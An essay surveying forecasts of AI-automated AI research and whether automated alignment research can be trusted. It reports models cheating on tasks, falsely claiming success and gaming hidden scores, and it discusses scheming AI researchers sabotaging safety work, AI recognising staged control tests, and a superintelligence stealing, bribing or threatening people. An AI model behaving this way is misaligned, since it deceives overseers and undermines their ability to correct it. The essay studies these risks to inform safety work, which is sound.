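While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, since better software gives the company more or better AI researchers. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(λ−β). Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which means that the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is above 1.

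Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so *r* is 1.2. When the software doubles, the extra research work raises the pace by 52%, but the next improvements are harder to find, which lowers it by 29%. Overall the pace rises by about 7%, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the software becomes about a thousand times better after ten doublings, which take about seven and a half months instead of ten.

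With a β of 0.7, *r* falls to 0.86. Each doubling then takes 7% longer than the last, and all ten doublings take about 14 months.

Progress therefore continues even if *r* is below 1, and the window may still be short. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) work through a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. They assume no losses from parallel work (λ is 1), so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They consider that roughly comparable to today's yearly gain in AI from software and hardware together, and it would start from AI that can already do all AI research. If *r* is 3 instead, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth less than eight.

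When *r* is above 1, the model predicts that software will become infinitely good in a finite time, which can't literally happen. At 1.2, all future doublings would fit into about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, meaning that the growth rate rises with the quantity that grows. They expect limits to bend the curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity, but nobody knows where it would bend.

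### How large the AI workforce would be

The model also needs a starting value for *R*. Chan and colleagues base their figure of at least millions of researchers on token counts. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests on AI research tasks, models wrote about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives the work of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

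This figure measures throughput. Twenty million researchers' worth of tokens may contain very few long chains of reasoning, and λ is the only part of the model that accounts for this.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing two growth rates. If the total research effort in a field doubles, and the software doubles 1.4 times over the same period, *r* is 1.4.

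That is what Epoch AI found for image recognition, the field with the best data. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in the field. Eth and Davidson also give its results for four other kinds of software:

| Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
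|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not given |
| Reinforcement learning, by data used | 1.6 | not given |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Eth and Davidson, AI software on fixed hardware | none | about 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden, at full automation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Chan and colleagues, three fields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 |

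Only the bottom three rows matter for AI research, and all three ranges include values above and below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate a 30% to 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating if the stock of chips stays fixed and people do not intervene.

These numbers depend heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, then raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because the number of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy improvements that each increase in hardware makes possible. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for returns that worsen over time. The result is close to the starting figure only because the large corrections largely cancel. They say they put little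 faith in the specific numbers.

The rows are also not fully independent, because both Forethought papers rely on the same Epoch data. Chan and colleagues take their values from a separate analysis by Ho and Whitfill, in which only one of the three 90% intervals lies wholly above 1.

Another weakness of all the historical estimates is that the number of chips grew quickly throughout the period. If some of the progress that researchers credit to ideas came from having more chips to test them on, *r* would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. Chan and colleagues also mention that the estimates could be too low, because most leave out improvements made after training and because a more capable AI may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

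### From returns to speed

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace in about 17 months if the first doubling takes four and a half months, as it does now. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

This result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of research, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden assume 0.6. If λ were 0.6 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 37 months. Two forecasters who agree on *r*, and therefore on whether progress accelerates, can still disagree by years about when it does.

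In another respect the 17 months may be too long, because the calculation starts at today's pace. Millions of additional researchers should raise the pace at once. Davidson and Houlden model this jump separately. They imagine that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster. Several methods suggest how much faster software would then improve:

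- Five AI researchers who estimated the gain directly gave answers that imply a tenfold increase.
- The same researchers' estimates for separate sources of gain, such as fewer bugs, imply a 28-fold increase.
- Interviews for *AI 2027* about working with fewer chips imply a 21-fold increase.
- A simple economic model gives a 15-fold increase.

Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They choose a median lower than most of the methods suggest, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

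In the economic model, software progress speeds up more when researchers think faster than when their number grows by the same factor. Thinking 30 times faster multiplies the pace of progress by 5.5, while having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8. On the same assumptions, AI that thinks 50 times faster than people would multiply the pace by about seven, and 50 times as many researchers at human speed would multiply it by about three.

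Davidson and Houlden use these inputs to simulate many possible futures. In about 60% of them, software alone produces more than three years of ordinary AI progress within one year, and in about 40% it takes less than four months. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, a model whose text mostly rambled, to the first ChatGPT. In about 20% of the simulations, software produces more than ten years of progress within one year.

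The initial jump explains most of this. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more chips, so software alone, at its usual pace, would take six years to match three years of overall progress. A jump to eight times that pace shortens the six years to nine months, even if the pace never rises again. A jump to twice the pace shortens them to three years, and a jump to 32 times shortens them to a little over two months. Whether *r* is slightly above or below 1 matters less over such a short period.

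Further AI progress would increase throughput much more than thinking speed. Davidson and Houlden quote a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that six years of ordinary progress would let a company run a thousand times as many AI systems, each thinking only four times faster. An AI that thinks at 50 times human speed would then reach 200 times. The systems would also be far more capable, so the long chains of reasoning that alignment may require could still get shorter.

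### Experiments that wait for chips

The most serious objection to these forecasts is that a company's chips limit how many experiments it can run. If its chips can test a thousand ideas a day and its AI researchers already propose 50,000, doubling the number of researchers mainly adds to the ideas waiting to be tested. The extra researchers can help choose better ideas to test, but each test still takes up chips.

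Davidson and Houlden allow for this by splitting research input into thinking and computing power. The share that belongs to thinking is α (alpha), and with a fixed number of chips, *r* becomes λα/β. In the example with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, an α of 0.5 lowers *r* from 1.2 to 0.6, and the ten doublings that took 7.5 months now take 20 months. Davidson and Houlden also set α to 0.5, but they use a β of 0.25, which brings *r* back to 1.2.

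The formula still assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of chips, though with diminishing returns. If progress requires a certain number of large experiments, more thinking will eventually add nothing without the chips to run them.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, they found that the answer depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. The need for larger experiments would not be an obstacle if small ones remained informative.

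The two assumptions lead to such different answers because they differ on whether more efficient training lets a company run more useful experiments. Suppose that a company's chips can run ten experiments at once, each a tenth the size of its largest training run. Researchers then make training twice as efficient. If experiments of the old size are still good enough, the company can now run 20 of them. But if it uses the gain to train a model that is effectively twice as large, and can learn about that model only from experiments a tenth of the new size, it can still run only ten, even though its workforce has grown.

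There is evidence for both assumptions. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But predicting how a known design will behave is easier than discovering a new one. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones, so a company that tested it only on a small scale could have underrated it.

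AI researchers might work around the chip shortage by removing mistakes before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the result is clear, or working on methods that need few chips, such as prompting. Eth and Davidson think these measures would help, but that progress might still be slower than with plenty of chips. This is one reason they lower their estimate of *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

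### Training each successor

The length of training runs also limits how many generations fit into a year, whatever the value of *r*. But an AI company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run.

Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson also cite an estimate by Davidson that retraining would make the time from full automation to superhuman AI between one and three times as long. When Davidson and Houlden add retraining to their simulations, the results hardly change.

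No one has shown that companies can keep shortening their training runs in this way while the models continue to improve. This is one of the more hopeful uncertainties for alignment, since a minimum of even a month per generation would leave time to examine each model before it trained the next.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

In *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a July 2026 study, Tom Cunningham and colleagues define the threshold for self-sustaining improvement as the point at which AI systems alone can make AI progress accelerate, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. According to Chan and colleagues, the gains from automation have not yet reached that threshold, but newer systems are probably approaching it.

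Passing the test would not prove that an explosion had begun, because the acceleration could be slight or brief. To measure the acceleration properly, economists would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, but companies do not publish enough of this data.

Chan and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek that includes hardware research. It finds that growth could in principle become explosive even if some tasks resist automation, as long as AI takes over the others quickly enough in both software and hardware research. There are no data yet on which tasks would resist automation.

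### When the window opens

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research are easy to confuse with forecasts of what happens afterwards. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes both. The first milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an "Automated Coder", and the last is superintelligence. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

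The model put the first milestone about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the milestone earlier, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's second-quarter update reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

These changes concern when the process starts. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2028 instead of 2029, people lose a year of preparation, but the time from then to superintelligence could be the same.

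An early start may nevertheless speed up what follows. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches its limits. The sooner AI takes over the research, the more improvements are left to find and the more likely *r* is to be above 1. If so, an early start would both leave less time to prepare and make a short window more likely.

### How long superintelligence would take

*AI 2027* gives the best-known forecast of the second kind. Davidson and Houlden report its medians as eight months from a superhuman coder to an AI far better than any person at AI research, then five more months to superintelligence in every intellectual field. The forecasters reached these figures mostly by estimating how long people would need to build such systems without AI's help, then allowing for the speed-up from AI. This method resembles the division by speed in the argument that AI has enough time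 for alignment, and it has the same weakness wherever part of the work does not speed up.

Davidson and Houlden convert the 13 months into their own measure, years of ordinary progress, and get about ten. Their model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that. They call the comparison very rough.

Other writers' estimates differ by much more. According to Davidson and Houlden, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats a transition within days or weeks as plausible, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If Erdil and Barnett are right, there might be no dangerous successor until much more hardware arrived, and the window could last for years.

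A median is not very informative when opinions and models differ this much. Genewein and colleagues observe that small uncertainties about the rate of exponential or hyperbolic growth soon become enormous uncertainties about the outcome.

### Byrnes's case for a much shorter window

Most of these forecasts assume that superintelligence will grow out of today's language models. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the risks of brain-like AI, expects it to come from a kind of system that nobody has invented yet.

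His evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, its outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times, and that it starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, yet people with brains of this design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a learning method much more powerful than a language model's must exist, and that it may be quite simple.

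Byrnes guesses that once researchers find the right method, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train and run an AI as capable as a person. He expects training to take a couple of weeks. He thinks developers would need between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, which by his reading involves millions of person-years.

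The gap is so large because Byrnes thinks the two kinds of AI would improve in different ways. Language models acquire human knowledge easily by imitating text, so they become useful early but are then hard to improve further. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself. By the time it could do anything that language models cannot, it would already have overcome most of the obstacles to superintelligence. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from scratch. Reaching the level of a skilled player was hard, but going far beyond it took little extra work.

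He therefore estimates that a method could go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years or less, and does not rule out that a single training run could do this within a week. This estimate does not depend on self-improvement. In terms of the growth model, improvements would be so easy to find that software would grow quickly even if *R* stayed the same. AI that did its own research would shorten the process only slightly, near the end.

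This would be close to the worst case for alignment. An AI of the new kind that could help with alignment would find it much easier to invent superintelligence, which would take only a little more tinkering, while alignment would still need difficult conceptual work. Byrnes thinks that even a developer with a large lead and excellent secrecy could prolong the process by months at most.

The weakest part of the case is the inference that superintelligence would arrive suddenly because the algorithm behind it is simple. One critic argues that somebody will first build an inferior version that needs a huge number of chips, and will combine it with language models. On this view, a system that automates much of AI research would exist more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Byrnes replies that the transition would be gradual only if some obstacle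 let the AI do impressive work but kept it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort, and he cannot think of one.

The chip estimate is also open to doubt. Another critic counts about 100 trillion connections in the brain. If each corresponds to one byte of a model, the model would take up 100 terabytes, far more than a gaming card can hold. Both this comparison and the estimate it challenges are crude.

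Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. They now do much more of the work at AI companies than such tools do, which counts against this part of his view. A better method could still exist, and capable language models might help someone find it sooner.

Superintelligence might also arrive before people lose control. A third critic points out that AI would still depend on power stations and supply chains run by people, and expects any technology that could replace them to need at least a year of physical experiments. Byrnes answers that a superintelligence could steal money, break into computers and bribe or threaten people within days or weeks. The length of the window after superintelligence appears depends on who is right, and none of the growth models covers that period.

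### The forecasts compared

None of these forecasts measures the window. Most start when AI can do software research, so part of the acceleration may be over before AI can design hardware and the window opens. They also end at a level of ability or a pace of progress, and people could lose control before or after that point.

| Source | Date | What it measures | Main assumptions | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
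| Bostrom | 2014 | human-level AI to superintelligence | AI may improve itself very quickly | days or weeks plausible |
| Eth and Davidson | March 2025 | full automation to much more advanced AI | fixed chips, *r* above 1 | possibly months |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | superhuman coder to superintelligence | human research time, shortened by AI | 13 months |
| Byrnes | 2025 | a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence | a new, brain-like kind of AI | 0 to 2 years |
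| Davidson and Houlden | August 2025 | three years of ordinary progress after full automation | fixed chips, median *r* of 1.2, median initial jump of 8 | under a year (about 60% likely) |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | full automation to ten times today's pace | *r* of about 1.4, no initial jump, no other bottlenecks | 17 months |

These models describe how fast capabilities grow but do not estimate how much alignment research is needed. Answering the opening question therefore requires a separate guess at that amount, as well as a window length from the table. In the earlier hypothetical example, alignment takes 30 years of research, done at 50 times human speed. That research fits into the 13 months of *AI 2027* if no more than about 1.6% of it has to wait for experiments or people. In a nine-month window, the limit is about 0.5%.

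## Whether AI can do alignment research that can be trusted

Even a large amount of alignment research done in this period is worth little if people cannot trust the results. The AI may mislead them on purpose, or it may try to help but make mistakes that neither it nor anyone else notices.

### Aligning one generation at a time

A leading plan for automated alignment research spreads the work over many generations of AI. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the plan step by step, then criticises it.

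The plan starts with an AI research agent, Agent 0, that is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent 1. Together they estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work, including on helping to align and assess Agent 2.

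People do less of the research in each round. At first they choose the questions and decide what the results mean, while AI writes code, runs experiments and monitors other models for misbehaviour. Later, AI invents its own methods and measures of alignment, and people act more like a foundation that pays for research and reads the reports. The hope is that if each agent is only a little more capable than the last, its predecessor will always be able to align it.

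Taking smaller steps does not automatically reduce the total risk, because more steps are needed. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of producing a scheming agent that everyone believes is safe, the chance that at least one does so is 40%. Taking 20 steps of half the size helps only if the risk of each step falls by more than half. More steps also take longer. At three months per training run, ten steps take two and a half years.

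If Agent 0 is scheming after all, it can sabotage the research from the start. The research may also fail openly, and people would then at least know not to release the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues set both dangers aside and worry instead that honest AIs and careful people could together produce a convincing but wrong safety estimate.

### How the safety estimate could be wrong without sabotage

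Experts can agree on the answers to some research questions, such as whether a proof is correct or a program runs. Other tasks require judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues call these fuzzy. A fuzzy task can still be easy to check, as when someone recognises a bus in a photograph without being able to say exactly how. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement on them is systematically wrong, and alignment research contains many such tasks.

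A developer cannot safely test a powerful AI's alignment by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe and seeing whether it does. Researchers instead test the AI's honesty in artificial situations, look for signs of deception in its internal workings, or study weaker models that they have made misaligned on purpose. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the powerful AI's alignment.

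Combining the results is just as hard. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, so they may all be wrong if the theory is wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much it matters whether tests share a flaw. Suppose that an agent is as likely to be scheming as not, that an honest agent passes every test, and that a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the agent passes ten independent tests, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every agent pass, the same ten passes leave a probability of about 9%.

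Human researchers make mistakes like these too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train AI on human approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so alert the model being tested. Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to have the same blind spots. They also produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry. Finally, arguments that a superintelligence is aligned may be too difficult for any person to follow.

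Current models make many errors, though people can often catch them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases.

Researchers in other sciences can recover from bad judgement by trying again. Physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led them to abandon it. They were wrong for decades without serious consequences. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, its developer may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

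Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train AI on related tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and hope that good judgement carries over to the harder tasks. But they could confirm this only if they were able to judge the harder tasks. Or they could use "scalable oversight", in which AI makes the checking easier. For example, two AIs could debate a paper until a person has to judge only the one point on which it depends. Some of these points will still need difficult judgement, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that may share an error. Bowkis and colleagues present both remedies as unsolved research problems, so their argument does not prove that the plan must fail.

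### The case for trying it

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes the most careful case for using AI to do alignment research. Carlsmith aims for AI that can safely do this research at least as well as the best human experts. In 2022, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, called such an AI a "minimum viable product" for alignment.

Carlsmith argues that building an AI that can be trusted to do alignment research is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. If people could eventually align a superintelligence alone, they could do it sooner with the help of AI researchers. If they could not, the AI researchers might make it possible. He expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of expert alignment research, so somebody will probably have an AI that could do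 the work for some time before any AI could escape.

Leike has long argued that people can check alignment research more easily than they can produce it. Carlsmith adds that at this stage they only have to judge work at the level of a very good human researcher, which they already do, and not the work of a superintelligence. He concedes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

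People checking an AI's research can also study the AI itself. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect does not seem able to invent one. Similarly, evidence that an AI is honestly trying to help can make up for some weakness in the checks on its results. Researchers could train an AI on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones they can still mark, before relying on it for problems they cannot. This doesn't work if the AI is scheming and behaves well only where people can check.

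Carlsmith is most hopeful about alignment research that people can check by experiment or mathematics. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, where, as in philosophy, people can do little more than think about the argument. He therefore wants to automate the experimental work first and use a huge amount of that work to develop better ways of checking everything else, including ways to detect scheming.

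This is the best answer to the weaknesses Bowkis and colleagues describe, because it would direct the first automated researchers at them. It still depends on people being able to trust the experiments that compare checking methods. Such an experiment could have AI hide errors in research and test which method finds them. People would know the right answers in advance, but the planted errors might be easier to find than natural ones.

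### The last human step and the first dangerous attempt

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) thinks that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI that does all further alignment research, building it is their last piece of alignment work, and they take no part in correcting it if they have aligned it badly. Conitzer doubts that people can do this last piece well when they have no clear idea of what self-improvement would lead to. He considers some automated alignment research better than nothing if self-improvement goes ahead anyway.

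Carlsmith's plan avoids part of this objection because people can stay involved. They could let the AI work at its own speed, read the results as they appear and step in when they find a problem. But Conitzer expects the process to become too fast, or its decisions too complex, for human judgement to help much. Human checking therefore answers his objection best in the early generations of AI, and less well in each later one.

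Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, has also doubted that an "AI scientist" will solve AI safety. One reason to share this doubt is that each new AI may fail in a new way. If so, no single discovery would solve the problem, and a burst of research before the first successor is built would not be enough. The generation-by-generation plan allows for this by repeating the research for each new AI.

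Yudkowsky objects that people must succeed the first time they try to align an AI powerful enough to kill them, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Carlsmith makes the milder point that capability researchers can start another training run if a mistake ruins one, but alignment researchers may not get a second chance after a mistake in a safety assessment.

Taking small steps is meant to make the first attempt to align a dangerous AI resemble the safer attempts before it. If Agent 7 is much like Agent 6, the methods that aligned Agent 6 will probably align Agent 7. But however small the steps are, one of them produces the first AI able to take control. A scheming AI that had behaved well because it could not win would then have a reason to misbehave. Earlier agents never had that choice, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about what the new one will do. Researchers can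 stage false opportunities to take control, but a capable AI may recognise them as tests.

Even if Yudkowsky is right, people can learn a great deal from failures in weaker systems, and some of those lessons may carry over to stronger ones. But they have to decide which lessons carry over before they can see whether they were right.

### Experiments with a score

AI has already found useful alignment methods for problems where a computer can score the results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, April 2026) reports an experiment on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. People may face the same problem when they have to train AI that knows more than they do.

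The weak model, with half a billion parameters, judged which of two chatbot answers was better and was often wrong. A model with four billion parameters had to learn from these judgements. The score was the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result).

Here the "best possible result" is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct judgements. A score of 0 means it did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

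In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed their own ideas and shared results, reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Much of this advantage may have come from the amount of work done. The nine AIs worked for a total of 800 hours, whereas two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112. The AIs also did better when each started from a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few ideas.

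The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another successful method failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly. Still, a method that nearly closes the gap on a small model may do little for a large one.

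The AIs also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which let them ignore the weak teacher. On the programming problems, they ran the programs. They worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tried a similar approach on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a better way to train a small model. Each attempt allowed about 30 minutes of training, and copying the behaviour of a stronger model was forbidden. A separate program scored the results on several tests and rejected any method that clearly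 damaged the model's general abilities.

The AIs made progress on all ten problems. Their leading methods also helped on a test the AIs had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a system in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. The models trained with the AIs' methods behaved better in almost every comparison.

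Chen and colleagues also asked for ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. On all seven, the AIs' best method beat the best human idea, after the AIs had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison was unequal because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the AIs could choose the best of about 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a direct comparison. More surprisingly, the AIs did no better when they started from a human idea.

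A further test came closer to the plan of having one generation align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten problems, so the two models may differ more in other ways.

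Cheating was rarer than in the first experiment. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly when an AI resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. They warn that their AIs were not trying hard to avoid detection, whereas a scheming AI would be.

In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the search several times on the same model. In each round, automated attackers try to make the model give harmful answers, and the successful attacks become training material. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as the researcher, proposes methods for training on these attacks, tests the methods using little compute and refines the most promising. A new version of the model replaces the old one only if it is safer and still follows instructions and answers harmless requests about as well as the original.

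Zheng and colleagues tested ReSI on four models. The average success rate of an attack method they had not used in training fell from 86% to 31%. The best of four leading models they tested for comparison had a rate of 57%. The models trained with ReSI mostly kept their other abilities, but one got noticeably worse at reasoning.

The process stopped after one to three successful rounds because no further candidate passed the checks, although almost a third of the attacks still worked. A wider search might have found more improvements. GPT-4o did the research in every round, and the improved model never took over. ReSI therefore shows that AI can repair a model repeatedly, but it does not test whether each generation can safely assess the next.

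### Research questions without a score

AI did much worse when nobody gave it a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two human-written papers that were not yet published. The first paper was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, and the second was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Only the first is close to alignment research.

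Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to run itself, and additional money for experiments. The original researchers graded its two papers as they would for a major conference, on a scale from one to six. They gave the first a two and the second a one, and rejected both.

The AI did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Its first hypotheses were much like those of the original researchers, but it abandoned them after small, weak tests. For the paper on personalities, it had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. On the other question, it tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

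The AI had enough time and money. Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even after Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline by a day. A copy of the AI repeatedly reviewed the drafts and never recommended accepting one. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The AI writing the papers responded by adding caveats when it should have started again.

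This is mixed evidence for the claim that checking research is easier than producing it. The AI reviewer recognised that both papers were not good enough, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. To show that it can judge research, the AI reviewer would also have to accept good papers.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better. They found no sign that the AI had faked or hidden results, so its failures look like poor judgement rather than sabotage.

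### Why safety research may speed up less than capability research

With a reliable score, an AI can propose a method, test it and learn from the result without waiting for a person. It can try many bad ideas because it can use the score to reject them. If it thinks faster, it can try more ideas in the same time, though experiments still limit its pace.

That limit can be severe even for measurable problems. In the study by Chen and colleagues, five AIs tried about 150 methods per problem. If they used the full 48 hours, each AI tried a method about every 96 minutes, including 30 minutes of training. An AI that thought 50 times faster would try only about three times as many methods in the same period, unless it had more chips to test several at once.

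Without a reliable score, speed also multiplies mistakes. Suppose one in a hundred of an AI's ideas works, and one in a hundred of the others only appears to work. Out of 10,000 ideas, 100 work and 99 only appear to. If the AI thinks 50 times faster and produces 500,000 ideas, 5,000 work and 4,950 only appear to. A person who picks an idea that appears to work is still wrong about half the time. The extra speed helps only if some of it is used to find a better way to distinguish the ideas that work from those that only appear to.

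Alignment research probably has a larger share of unmeasurable problems than capability research. A capability researcher can usually see whether a model got better at programming. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, since an AI that learns to hide its misbehaviour may appear to have become safer. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that capability can eventually be measured by real-world results, such as revenue or the number of chips produced, while people always have to rely on their own judgement to assess alignment.

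The problems that researchers can measure today may also be the quickest to test. Chen and colleagues point out that more serious failures might appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see one. They expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability. Faster chips would shorten these tests somewhat by speeding up the AI under test, but they would not shorten the time it spends waiting for other programs or people.

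There are reasons to expect a smaller difference between alignment and capability research. Carlsmith notes that capability research also requires judgement, for example in choosing which experiments to run. An AI that flatters its developers or cheats on tests will mislead capability researchers as well. Companies that want AI to design products or cure diseases also need ways to check its work, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. But Carlsmith fears that these methods may come too late if companies first use AI mainly to make AI more capable.

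Even a modest difference could determine which kind of research finishes first. In the earlier example, alignment research finished second at every speed once a tenth of it could not be accelerated. That tenth includes any judgement that has to stay at human speed.

### What more research time would change

More research time helps with some of these objections much more than with others. The table assumes that AI gets the extra time by thinking faster, while people get no more calendar time.

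| Objection | Effect of more AI research time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There is too little time to find remedies for known, measurable failures | largely removed | AI can test many methods, as long as it has chips for the experiments |
| Tests may not reveal how a powerful AI will behave | reduced | AI can develop better tests, but nobody can safely try the real situation |
| Results may share an error | unchanged if copies of one model do all the work, otherwise reduced | different models and methods are less likely to fail together |
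| People may be unable to follow the research | reduced or made worse | AI can use the time to simplify its arguments or to produce more of them |
| AI has poor judgement about open questions | unchanged so far | the AIs that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not use the time they had |
| The AI researcher may be scheming | unchanged or made worse | it can use the time for sabotage, unless other researchers find a way to detect it |
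| Building the AI researcher is the last human step | unchanged | people take this step before the AI's research begins |
| The first dangerous attempt must succeed | reduced | AI can rehearse on weaker systems, but the real attempt is still the first |

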